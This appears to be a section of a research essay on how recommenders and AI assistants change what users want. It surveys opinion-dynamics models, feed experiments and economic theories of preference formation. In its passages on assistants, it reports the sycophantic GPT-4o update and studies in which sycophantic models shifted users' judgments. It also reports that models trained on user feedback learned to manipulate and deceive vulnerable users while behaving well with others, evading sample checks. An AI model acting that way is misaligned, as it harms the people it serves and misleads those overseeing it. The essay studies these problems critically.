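The first part is a weighted average of opinions in her network, and $a$ is its share of the total. The second is her response to the recommendation, which shrinks as $u$ gets further from what she already thinks, at a rate controlled by the sensitivity $\alpha$. Grünter and colleagues base this decline on confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour views close to their own.

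With $\alpha=4$, a recommendation $u$ below 0.7835 allows only one lasting consensus, at $u$. Above 0.7835, a second stable consensus appears much farther from the target, starting at about 0.22 and moving down as the recommendation gets stronger. If everyone begins at 0.5 and the platform recommends 0.5, they stay there. If it recommends 0.9, they move down to 0.05, because a group that already agrees reaches 0.9 only if it starts above about 0.55. A stronger recommendation can therefore leave people farther from the target than a modest one.

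The second outcome doesn't require a network, since a person with no friends would have the same two stable opinions. When everybody agrees, the average of the neighbours' opinions is the shared opinion, so the network weights drop out and a consensus $x$ only has to satisfy $x = u\,e^{-\alpha(u-x)^2}$. Peers can still affect which of the two opinions a group reaches, because friends who have accepted the recommendation can pull someone across the tipping point.

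The result depends heavily on how rejecting a recommendation affects a person's opinion. In Grünter and colleagues' formula, the response to a recommendation that is much too strong is close to 0, so the recommendation pulls her towards neutrality instead of leaving her opinion unchanged. Suppose the response were $x + (u-x)e^{-\alpha(u-x)^2}$ instead, so that she moves a smaller fraction of the way towards the recommendation the less she agrees with it. Then the only possible consensus is $u$, and the second outcome disappears. Some people may well react to a recommendation that is too strong by moving away from it, but this reaction is an assumption of the model, so the model can't be evidence for it. Two other assumptions are that everyone is equally sensitive and that any two people influence each other equally.

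Personalized recommendations avoid the problem. Grünter and colleagues prove that the fastest way to move people to the target is to recommend each person something a little ahead of their current opinion. At $\alpha=4$, this means recommending 0.35 to someone at 0 and 0.68 to someone at 0.5. Everyone then reaches the designer's chosen target of 1 from any starting point, so there is a single outcome, as with the reference data.

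Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, ask whether a platform's own objective has a sensible solution. In their model, from July 2026, the platform chooses recommendations over an unlimited period to minimise a cost. Engagement, which they measure by how well recommendations line up with opinions, lowers the cost. Polarisation, strong recommendations and several other things raise it. For one user with opinion $x$ on one topic, the cost at each moment is

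$$-w_E\,xu + w_P\,x^2 + w_D\,(x-x_{\text{eq}})^2 + w_X\,u^2 + w_C\,(u-x)^2,$$

where $x_{\text{eq}}$ is the opinion she would settle on without recommendations. The weights apply to engagement ($w_E$), extreme opinions ($w_P$), departures from $x_{\text{eq}}$ ($w_D$), the strength of recommendations ($w_X$), and the gap between a recommendation and her opinion ($w_C$). The standard theory for such problems applies if

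$$w_D + w_P + w_C > \frac{(w_E + 2w_C)^2}{4\,(w_X + w_C)}.$$

With many users and topics, the condition uses the least favourable value of each weight. If all four penalties have a weight of 1, the weight on engagement has to stay below about 2.9.

Above that limit, the platform may have no best policy. Suppose the engagement weight is 4, and the user's inner belief is 0 and pulls on her opinion with a strength of 0.1. The platform can then hold her opinion at $x$ by recommending $1.1x$, at a cost of $-1.18x^2$ per unit of time. Since lower costs are better, the platform always gains by making her more extreme. Real opinions presumably have limits, in which case the platform would push her to one of them. Mariano and Frasca also find cases in which a policy is optimal but opinions are unstable, and others in which policies can get ever closer to the lowest cost without reaching it. When the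 condition fails, these problems are possible but not certain.

In these cases the platform's objective is at fault, and users' preferences remain well-defined. Mariano and Frasca assume that everyone has a fixed inner belief, and that without recommendations opinions would return to a single equilibrium. A learner could in principle aim for that equilibrium, which it would find by switching off the recommendations and waiting. The users Wei and colleagues describe have no inner belief to return to, so switching off the generator would leave them with whatever tastes they had acquired by then.

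## Evidence that recommenders and assistants change what users want

A field experiment on the social network X came close to testing what happens when a platform switches off its recommendations. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) moved people from X's algorithmic feed to a chronological one for seven weeks and found no measurable change in their political views. But people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative. The algorithm may give people preferences that they keep after it is switched off. There are also less dramatic explanations, and most of the evidence on recommenders and assistants is similarly ambiguous.

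### Four effects that can look alike

Suppose a music service fills a listener's playlists with jazz for a month, and afterwards she plays twice as much jazz as before. Any of four effects could explain this.

| Effect | What changed | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| New information | She now expects certain albums to be good | Ask what she expects of each album before and after the month |
| Altered exposure | The service still puts jazz at the top of her page | Give her the same page as a listener who never had the playlists |
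| Habit | She puts on jazz while cooking, without thinking any more highly of it | Compare what she plays with what she would choose in advance |
| Changed evaluation | She likes the same recordings more than she used to | Have both listeners hear and rate the same recordings, months later and away from the service |

Only a changed evaluation means that she ranks the same options differently given the same information. It is also the hardest effect to establish, because a researcher has to rule out the others. Even the test in the last row is not conclusive, since she may have discovered that she was always going to like jazz. A lasting shift in the ratings of someone who already knew jazz well would be better evidence of a new taste, because she would have less to discover.

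### Films, short videos and phone use

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated exposure from information in a six-month experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they randomly divided the 750 films that the site's algorithm ranked highest into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It asked users how good they expected some films in the second group to be, which brought those films to mind without recommending them. It did neither for the third group.

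Users watched 1.2% of the films that the site neither recommended nor asked about in the survey. Asking about a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised it by 1.8 points. So reminding people that a film exists accounts for about a ninth of the effect of recommendation, or somewhat more if a survey question is a weaker reminder than a place on the home page. Much of the rest seems to come from the information a recommendation gives. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. It also made them more likely to open the film's details page.

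This is good evidence that recommendations change what people expect from a film, but the experiment didn't test whether they change how much people enjoy it. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a procedure for collecting such expectations more widely, which would help other researchers measure the effect of information. Ratings given after viewing are harder to interpret. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) cites a 2013 study by Adomavicius and colleagues in which seeing a system's rating of a product influenced consumers' own ratings. It's unclear whether this changed how much they enjoyed the product or only the scores they gave it.

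A change in what users see can outlast the intervention that caused it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform in which 28 celebrities told people to go to bed. For about a week in 2022, the platform gave these videos a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and ended the boost for each user once one of the videos had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 people, half of them from the boosted group, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

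Luo and colleagues think that many users already liked celebrity videos before the campaign, although the usage figures alone could suggest that the campaign created the interest. In their account, the recommender had underestimated this interest and rarely showed such videos, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The reminders produced new data, and the recommender then showed people more celebrity content. The changes in what the platform recommended fit this account, but they would also fit if the reminders had created a new interest that the recommender then detected. To separate the two explanations, the platform could have stopped the recommender from learning from the campaign for half of the boosted users. If their use had also stayed high, the recommender's update couldn't have been the whole explanation.

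The best evidence of habit comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022). In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their phone use. For three weeks, the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, so about a fifth of the effect remained.

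Another part of the experiment suggests that this wasn't a change in how much people value social media. Some participants could set daily time limits on their own apps. Although they had no financial reason to do so, 89% used the feature, and their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's 2026 report, also called *Digital addiction*, estimates that people would use these apps 31% less without self-control problems, which habit makes worse. A learner that treats hours of use as a measure of preference would count this excess as something users want. Allcott and colleagues also acknowledge that habit formation can reflect learning. Some participants may have found during the three weeks that they didn't miss Instagram much, in which case part of the remaining 12 minutes is due to information.

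### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X with 4,965 participants. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one gave answers about policy and current events that were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime.

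Switching the algorithm off changed the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. About three times as many people began with the algorithm on as with it off, so the experiment had enough participants to detect whether switching off undid the effect of switching on. Neither change affected which party people identified with or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

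The asymmetry may simply come from changes in which accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those accounts, which put their posts in the chronological feed too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had never switched. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) had already raised this problem with earlier experiments, noting that temporarily changing a feed doesn't undo an algorithm's effect on which accounts a person follows. Switching off the algorithm therefore doesn't restore the exposure people would have had without it, and a learner can't find their original preferences by doing so.

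By the four-way test, the change in views is real but its cause is unclear. Participants ranked the same policy areas whichever feed they used, so a different set of options can't explain the change. But they had seen different news and arguments for seven weeks, and they answered while still on their assigned feeds. New information could have led them to different conclusions without changing what they cared about. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other measured differences, but they can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control.

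### Small effects and null results on other feeds

Researchers working with Meta found no such effects in large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) summarises two of them, in which Nyhan and colleagues reduced people's exposure to politically like-minded sources and Guess and colleagues reduced their exposure to reshared posts. Neither change reduced polarisation. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one didn't measurably change political attitudes either, although it changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less. These results are evidence that the feed doesn't change attitudes quickly. But participants had already used the algorithm, so these experiments have the same weakness as the one that switched off the algorithm on X.

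Targeting particular posts has had more effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people in the United States for the last seven days of a ten-day experiment. When the extension pushed hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts far down the feed, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. When it added such posts, they felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals that only just exclude zero. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but this difference was no longer detectable in the survey afterwards. Most participants didn't notice any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

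A much longer experiment found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people over six months. Some of the algorithms favoured compassionate or bridge-building posts, and one added news from a range of reliable sources. Together, they reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap in warmth between the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X, and people reported slightly worse experiences.

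Stray and colleagues found no effect on most of their ten main outcomes, including well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence. If the ten outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level, so the result on polarisation isn't very strong by itself. It is more convincing because the estimates for all five algorithms went in the same direction and because Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. The algorithm that added news reduced polarisation without making people better informed, at least on the questions the researchers asked, which is weak evidence against new information as the explanation.

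*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested video recommendations in four experiments with 8,883 people, using an imitation of YouTube built for the study. In three experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. At each step, one version of the site offered two videos from each side, while the other offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that didn't. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

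The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their opinions. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the same study of the minimum wage, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05. A fourth experiment, which gave people sequences of increasingly extreme videos, also found little evidence that YouTube's recommendations radicalise people on a large scale.

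These experiments clearly altered exposure without noticeably changing opinions, but the difference in exposure was small. Among committed liberals and conservatives, the slanted version changed the political mix of the chosen videos by 6 to 12 percentage points, or about a quarter to half of one video per person over four choices. The videos themselves could change attitudes. When Liu and colleagues gave moderates a liberal first video instead of a conservative one, the effect on their attitudes was two to three times the smallest effect of the algorithm that the experiments could reliably detect. A recommender that changed most of what someone watched for a year might therefore have a larger effect, but nobody could infer its size from a 23-minute session. Liu and colleagues also cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges increased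 consumption of balanced news but had no detectable effect on attitudes.

Companies' own tests show that short experiments can miss much of an effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes an experiment in which YouTube made its home page more diverse. The number of people who watched something every day rose, and the effect was still growing after four months. When the music service Pandora changed how many adverts it played, some effects after a year were more than double those after two months. Both tests measured what people did, so the growth could come from habit, learning or adjustment by the recommender. Stray and colleagues expect users to adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, which would make their six-month result close to the full effect, but the Pandora test suggests that effects can take longer to develop.

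### Opinions formed with an assistant

Experiments on AI assistants have mostly measured opinions and beliefs. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite three of the best known. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's own views on policy issues. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, when given basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that a brief conversation with an AI about a conspiracy theory people believed in reduced their belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

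The result on conspiracy theories is the strongest evidence of a lasting effect, and that effect probably comes from information. If an AI answers someone's arguments and she stops believing that a government faked a disaster, she may still care about the same things as before. This is Bob's case in reverse, with a change in beliefs that a learning system could mistake for a new taste.

The writing experiment is harder to classify because a slanted suggestion may contain an argument the writer hadn't thought of, but she may also come to believe what she wrote because she wrote it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a long line of experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less. This happens most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. A person who casually picks one of two chatbot answers might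 therefore later prefer that kind of answer partly because she picked it. In that case, asking her to compare them would create some of the preference that the reward model is meant to estimate.

Sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to tell people what they want to hear, can affect later judgments too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. After talking to a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so their ratings favoured the behaviour that had changed their judgment. The experiments measured these effects soon after the conversation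 and can't show whether they lasted.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Even if heavy use does cause dependence, the dependence could be a habit people would rather not have, as with social media.

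### Training that rewards influence

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Tests with a small number of users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off.

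As with the heart reactions at Meta, the signal measured something users liked in the moment. OpenAI's account is good evidence that user feedback can make a model more sycophantic. OpenAI didn't measure whether the model changed what users wanted, so its account isn't evidence of such a change.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two with vulnerable users on average, so an engineer who checked that sample could easily conclude that the model was safe.

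The simulated users rewarded manipulation because the language models playing them did. The experiments therefore show that training can find and exploit users who reward manipulation, if they exist, but not how common they are among real people. The experiments also don't require a lasting change in anyone's preferences, since a model can get a thumbs-up from someone who is vulnerable during a conversation and regrets it the next day.

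### Feedback loops between chatbots and beliefs

A chatbot trained on what people write may repeat their beliefs back to them, and they may then express those beliefs more strongly in what they write next. In "The Lock-in Hypothesis", Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop entrenches existing beliefs and makes them less diverse. The loop had this effect in their simulations with language models. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions were released.

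The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks. Either change would make the conversations more alike even if no one changed their mind. The text is also weak evidence of users' beliefs if an assistant helped write it. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which this help altered the tone, vocabulary and even the meaning of people's writing, and made their content more alike. A model trained on this text could learn the assistant's habits as if they were the users' preferences.

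Tomašev and colleagues model a slower form of lock-in, in which a personal assistant holds someone to the values she used to have. Let $V$ be her values, $M$ the assistant's estimate of them, and $E$ the values that would suit her current circumstances. Leaving out her friends and random exploration, the model is

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t).$$

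She learns from her circumstances at rate $w$, the assistant learns about her at rate $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of its influence on her. If her circumstances change by a steady amount $v$ at each step, these rules imply that she ends up behind them by

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $w = 0.1$ and no assistant, she is ten steps behind. An assistant with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$ leaves her fifty steps behind, or fourteen if it learns ten times faster. The engineer can measure how quickly an assistant updates its picture of a user, but the conclusion also depends on $\alpha$, which the persuasion experiments don't provide. They tested models that argued for a position or had a slant, whereas the assistant here pulls people back towards their own past.

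### Lasting changes and effects between users

To show that a recommender had changed people's evaluations, a study would have to combine features that these experiments have only separately. Aridor and colleagues measured what people expected before they chose. Allcott and colleagues followed people for six weeks after the payments ended, and Costello and colleagues for two months after the conversation. A combined study could give two randomly assigned groups different recommendations for a year, switch both to the same feed, wait several months, and then ask everyone to rate the same songs or videos in full. It would also have to reset the accounts they follow and what the recommender had learned about them, or Gauthier and colleagues' problem would return. None of the feed experiments did this, so they can't establish a lasting change in evaluation, and their null results can't rule one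 out.

Effects that pass from one user to another are even harder to measure. Almost all of these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals and compared them with everyone else. This assumes that one person's feed doesn't affect another person's answers, which *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* points out is clearly false on a social network. If a treated user posts fewer angry messages, her friends in the control group see fewer too, and the measured difference between the groups shrinks. Such an experiment also misses the social multiplier, as does testing a price cut on 1% of players. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to have a larger effect on a whole platform, partly because less polarised people share less polarising posts and partly because creators would adapt. This is plausible, but their design can't test it.

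*Opinion dynamics* describes experiments with smaller groups in which people's opinions became more extreme after they talked with like-minded others, while discussion in mixed groups reduced hostility between parties. These experiments show that people influence each other, but they don't measure how much of a recommender's effect spreads from person to person. To measure that, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole friendship groups and also survey friends whose own feeds had stayed the same. Recruiting whole groups is difficult, as Bursztyn and colleagues found with their campus-wide deactivation. A platform could run such a study much more easily by introducing a new algorithm in one city at a time.

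## How preference formation on AI platforms differs from markets

Shops, employers and advertisers influenced what people want long before recommender systems existed. If AI platforms shape preferences only in the same ways, then the thesis that value learning has an ill-posed target applies equally to any attempt to learn what people want from what they buy. So it matters whether the platforms also shape preferences in new ways.

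### How markets shape tastes

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed research from several social sciences and identified five ways in which markets and other economic institutions affect preferences. He gives an example of each:

- They frame choices. In bargaining experiments by Hoffman and colleagues, people offered others less money when the experimenters called the task an exchange and made them earn their role in a quiz.
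- They attach rewards to activities. In Upton's study of 1,261 prospective blood donors, an offer of money made committed donors substantially less likely to give blood.
- They affect which norms are worth having. Buyers of Thai rice can check its quality and deal with strangers, while buyers of raw rubber can't check and rely on people they trust.
- They give people tasks. Swedish workers whose jobs became more passive between 1968 and 1974 also became more passive in their leisure and politics.
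- They change how people raise children. Across 79 mostly non-literate societies, the way people made a living predicted whether they trained children to comply or to assert themselves.

Bowles counts something as a preference only if it explains what a person does outside the situation in which she acquired it. The bargaining experiments don't meet this standard, and he thinks they brought out selfish behaviour that people were already capable of. Karasek's Swedish result is better evidence of a change in preferences because he studied changes in the jobs themselves, so passive people choosing passive jobs can't easily explain it. Bowles concedes that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. In a later experiment, reported in *Endogenous Social Preferences* (2005), Carpenter found that people cared less about others in more anonymous settings and that market competition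 reduced their concern further.

Some market relationships offer more opportunity to shape people than others. A grocer has no reason to care about a customer's character and sees her only briefly. An employer has a reason to care about a worker's character, because no contract can fully specify how hard she will work, and a long relationship gives the employer time to change her attitudes. By this reasoning, an AI platform is more like an employer than a grocer. Its terms of service don't specify how much time a user will spend on the platform or what she will enjoy, but both affect its revenue, and she may use it for years.

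### Advertising as a complement

*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) explains advertising without any change in tastes, even though advertising seems like an obvious case of companies changing them. It puts adverts into a fixed utility function alongside the products. An advert and its product are complements, like films and popcorn, so the advert raises demand for the product.

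This works even if an advert tells people nothing. Zizzo's encyclopedia article, also called *Endogenous Preferences*, notes that Becker and Murphy looked at the ten American companies that spent the most on advertising relative to sales. Many of them sold products such as chewing gum, beer and cola, with adverts that conveyed little or no information. Complementarity also works in the other direction. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker and Murphy use it to explain why people in one study paid more attention to adverts for a car after buying it.

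An advert can increase demand for a product and still make the viewer worse off. Suppose a woman's old shoes are worth $50 to her, and a new pair, which costs $40, is worth $80. She keeps the old pair because the new one is worth only $30 more to her, which is less than its price. One advert makes the new pair seem glamorous, and another makes her ashamed of the old pair.

| | Value of old pair | Value of new pair | What she does | Value she ends up with, after paying |
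|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advert | $50 | $80 | Keeps the old pair | $50 |
| Glamour | $50 | $100 | Buys the new pair | $60 |
| Shame | $30 | $80 | Buys the new pair | $40 |

Both adverts make the new pair worth $50 more to her than the old one, so her choice of shoes can't distinguish the adverts. The value of each pair to her differs by $20 between the adverts, which is another example of the unknown $g(S)$, with the advert as her environment. Becker and Murphy's approach suggests a way to learn it. They call an advert a good if people would pay to see it, and a bad if people would have to be paid to see it. She would pay up to $10 to see the glamorous advert and up to $10 to avoid the other.

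Quiggin (2006), in *becker and murphy on advertising*, points out that adverts that make people discontented are complements too, and concludes that most advertising is a bad. Becker nearly agrees, saying that consumer behaviour is in some ways easier to explain if many adverts lower utility. People often decide how much advertising to see, and researchers can observe some of these choices. *An Empirical Analysis of Complementarities Between the Consumption of Goods and Advertisements* notes that people change channels or click away from online videos. These choices are informative about $g$ only if the person judges adverts by the same standard before and after seeing them. If the advert changes her idea of what shoes are for, her earlier willingness to avoid it reflects only her earlier opinion.

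### One example with prices and without

With fixed utility functions, we can also isolate the effect of scarcity. Suppose Nina and Omar each value a unit of an item at 1 plus the amount of that item the other has. They first buy goods in a Fisher market, the setting Zhao and colleagues studied. The market has one unit of each of two goods, and Nina and Omar each have $1 to spend. Both always want more, so they spend all their money, and the prices of the two goods add up to $2.

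Both goods must cost $1. If good 1 cost more than good 2, one of the two people, say Nina, would have at least half of good 1. She would pay the higher price only if good 1 were worth more to her than good 2, so Omar would need to have more of good 1 than of good 2. Nina has whatever Omar doesn't, so she would have at least half of good 1 and even more of good 2. She couldn't afford this, because half of each good already costs $1 in total. Good 2 can't cost more than good 1 for the same reason.

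Suppose prices are equal and Nina has more than half of good 1. Omar then has less than half of good 1 and more than half of good 2. This makes good 2 worth more to Nina, so she would rather switch to it. In the only equilibrium, each person has half of each good. Both goods are then worth 1.5 per unit to both people, so neither can gain by changing. Crowding onto good 1 can't last because it raises the price. If they both spent everything on good 1, it would cost $2 and good 2 would be free, so they would want good 2 as well.

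Now replace the goods with two free videos that any number of people can watch, and give each person one unit of attention. If Omar spends a share $b$ of his attention on video 1, then to Nina

$$\text{video 1 is worth } 1+b, \qquad \text{video 2 is worth } 1+(1-b) = 2-b.$$

Nina watches only video 1 if $b$ is above one half and only video 2 if it is below. At exactly one half, she is indifferent between the videos. Omar responds to her in the same way. In equilibrium, they therefore both watch only video 1, both watch only video 2, or both split their attention evenly. The even split is unstable, because if Omar drifts to 51% on video 1, Nina's best response is to watch only video 1, and then he will do the same.

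Having several equilibria isn't bad for Nina and Omar, since each gets 2 units of utility when they watch the same video, compared with 1.5 at the even split. But as with the two songs, a learner trained on their viewing would incorrectly treat the equilibrium as a preference.

Scarcity ensures a unique outcome here because Nina and Omar are the whole market, so neither can have more of a good without leaving the other with less. It doesn't ensure one in general. In the earlier market, where a big trader keeps the prices equal, two small traders can settle on either good, because both choosing the same one doesn't change its price. Friends choosing a phone are usually in the same position as the small traders.

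Free content doesn't guarantee several equilibria either. If Nina and Omar got bored with a video quickly enough to meet the condition of moderate social influence, the even split would be the only equilibrium.

### Costly purchases and free feedback

Someone who buys the wrong phone loses money, so she has a reason to think first, and the price she accepts is some evidence of how much she wants it. A thumbs-up is free and shows little more than approval at that moment. When supply is limited, more purchases also raise the price and discourage other buyers, whereas more clicks usually move an item up the page and attract more clicks.

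Commercial television gave people free content for decades. Becker and Murphy argue that broadcast adverts tend to lower viewers' utility and that the programmes compensate viewers for watching them. They compare such adverts to divorce and unemployment, which make people worse off and lead them to drink and smoke more. A company could therefore give away content and profit from adverts that make viewers worse off, without using any AI.

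A price also shows only how strong a preference is now, not whether it existed before the seller got involved. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create, so people's choices aren't always independent evidence of what is good for them. That is right, but it also applies to the company whose advert made the woman ashamed of her shoes.

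### Who chooses what people see

In an ordinary market, a person's tastes come from many sources that nobody coordinates. Bowles cites 1950s research in which personal contact was considerably more effective than advertising at getting people to switch brands of food and soap. He compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which people pick up from friends and rivals more than from broadcasters or teachers.

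On a social platform, the operator also decides which friends a user hears from. A simple model that Bowles uses for the spread of cultural traits shows why this could matter. Let $p$ be the share of people with a taste for jazz. People adopt tastes partly for the benefits and partly because the tastes are common, and jazz spreads if

$$\alpha\sigma(p-k) > (1-\alpha)(b_0 - b_J).$$

Here $b_J$ and $b_0$ are the average benefits of having the taste and of not having it, $\alpha$ is the weight on conformity, $\sigma$ is its strength, and $k$ is the share above which conformity helps jazz spread. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, and people without the taste are better off by 0.1. Jazz then spreads only if more than 60% of people already like it. If 50% like it, it declines. But if people judge how common the taste is from their feeds, and the operator shows them enough posts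 by jazz fans to make 50% look like 65%, jazz spreads even though people benefit more from not having the taste.

Markets also change who meets whom, for instance when people leave their village for work, but nobody chooses each migrant's contacts individually. A platform operator can choose which contacts to show each user, and the effects can last, as when some people on X began following new accounts after switching to the algorithmic feed.

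In a market, an employer comes closest to this much control. A manager decides what someone does for most of the day and often whom she does it with. Kohn and his collaborators studied male employees in Japan, Poland and the United States, and found that men who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in raising their children. By following the same people over time, they found that jobs affected personality, in addition to personality affecting which jobs people got. No feed experiment has produced comparable evidence that changes carry over into other parts of life. A typical user also has several apps, a job, and friends she meets in person, so an operator usually controls only part of what influences her.

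### One model for everybody

When a friend recommends a song, the listener knows whose taste it reflects, and other listeners get recommendations from different friends. But developers usually train an assistant on pooled feedback from many people, and the same model then answers everyone. In a graph of who influences whom, the model is a point with arrows to and from every user, so people who will never meet can influence each other through it.

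Suppose user $i$ would like a level of formality $a_i$ in writing if she had never used the assistant. With the assistant, her taste becomes

$$x_i = (1-b)\,a_i + bM,$$

where $M$ is how formally the assistant writes and $b$ is the strength of its influence. Retraining sets $M$ to the users' average taste $\bar x$ plus a slant $e$, which might arise because people who like formal writing give more feedback. Averaging over all users gives

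$$\bar x = (1-b)\,\bar a + b(\bar x + e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar x = \bar a + \frac{b}{1-b}\,e.$$

With $b = 0.6$ and a slant of one point, the average taste rises by 1.5 points. If developers had trained the assistant only once, on the tastes people had before using it, the rise would have been 0.6 points. Retraining multiplies the effect by 2.5, the same social multiplier as in the online game. Friends have slants too, but if these are independent they mostly cancel out across a large population, whereas a shared model's slant pushes everyone in the same direction. The model's influence is like that of the leader whom a million people copy, except that the model also learns from the people it influences.

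This kind of influence is difficult to measure. If everyone uses the same version, $M$ is the same for all users, as in Manski's groups with identical averages, so a researcher can't estimate its effect by comparing them. The company could give different versions to random groups. It could also compare users before and after a new release, but other things may change at the same time. Users can't easily correct for the influence either, because an assistant's answer has nothing like a download count to show how other people's opinions affected it.

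Like a retrained assistant, a market price depends on everyone's choices, and everyone responds to it. The important difference is usually the direction of the feedback. When demand for a scarce good rises, its price goes up, which reduces demand, while the retrained assistant reinforces its own slant.

Markets can still change how a whole society values things. Bowles describes Bohannan's study of the Tiv in Nigeria, who kept everyday goods, prestige goods and rights in women in separate spheres of exchange. They morally judged only exchanges between spheres. General-purpose money then gave everything a common measure, and the separation broke down. So the influence of a shared model has a precedent, but it affects specific opinions and tastes that money and prices do not affect.

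### Speed, personalisation and exit

Many of the changes Bowles discusses took years or generations. A recommender can respond to a click in seconds, and a company can replace the model behind an assistant for all its users within days. Still, people's attitudes can change quickly without computers. In an experiment Bowles cites, Breer and Locke gave people sets of tasks for less than four hours. The tasks changed a wide range of the participants' attitudes, including values about the individual and society that the researchers had never mentioned. A change that quick may also fade quickly, so the speed of influence isn't a good measure of its importance.

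A good salesperson also adapts to each customer, but AI assistants have access to much more information. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal assistant that remembers details a user mentioned only once and makes suggestions without being asked. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Muse and Dots, OpenAI's rival product, can use emails, logins and calendars. Personalisation should make the influence of a shared model less uniform, because $M$ differs between users. But if the underlying model has a slant, every personalised version may inherit it.

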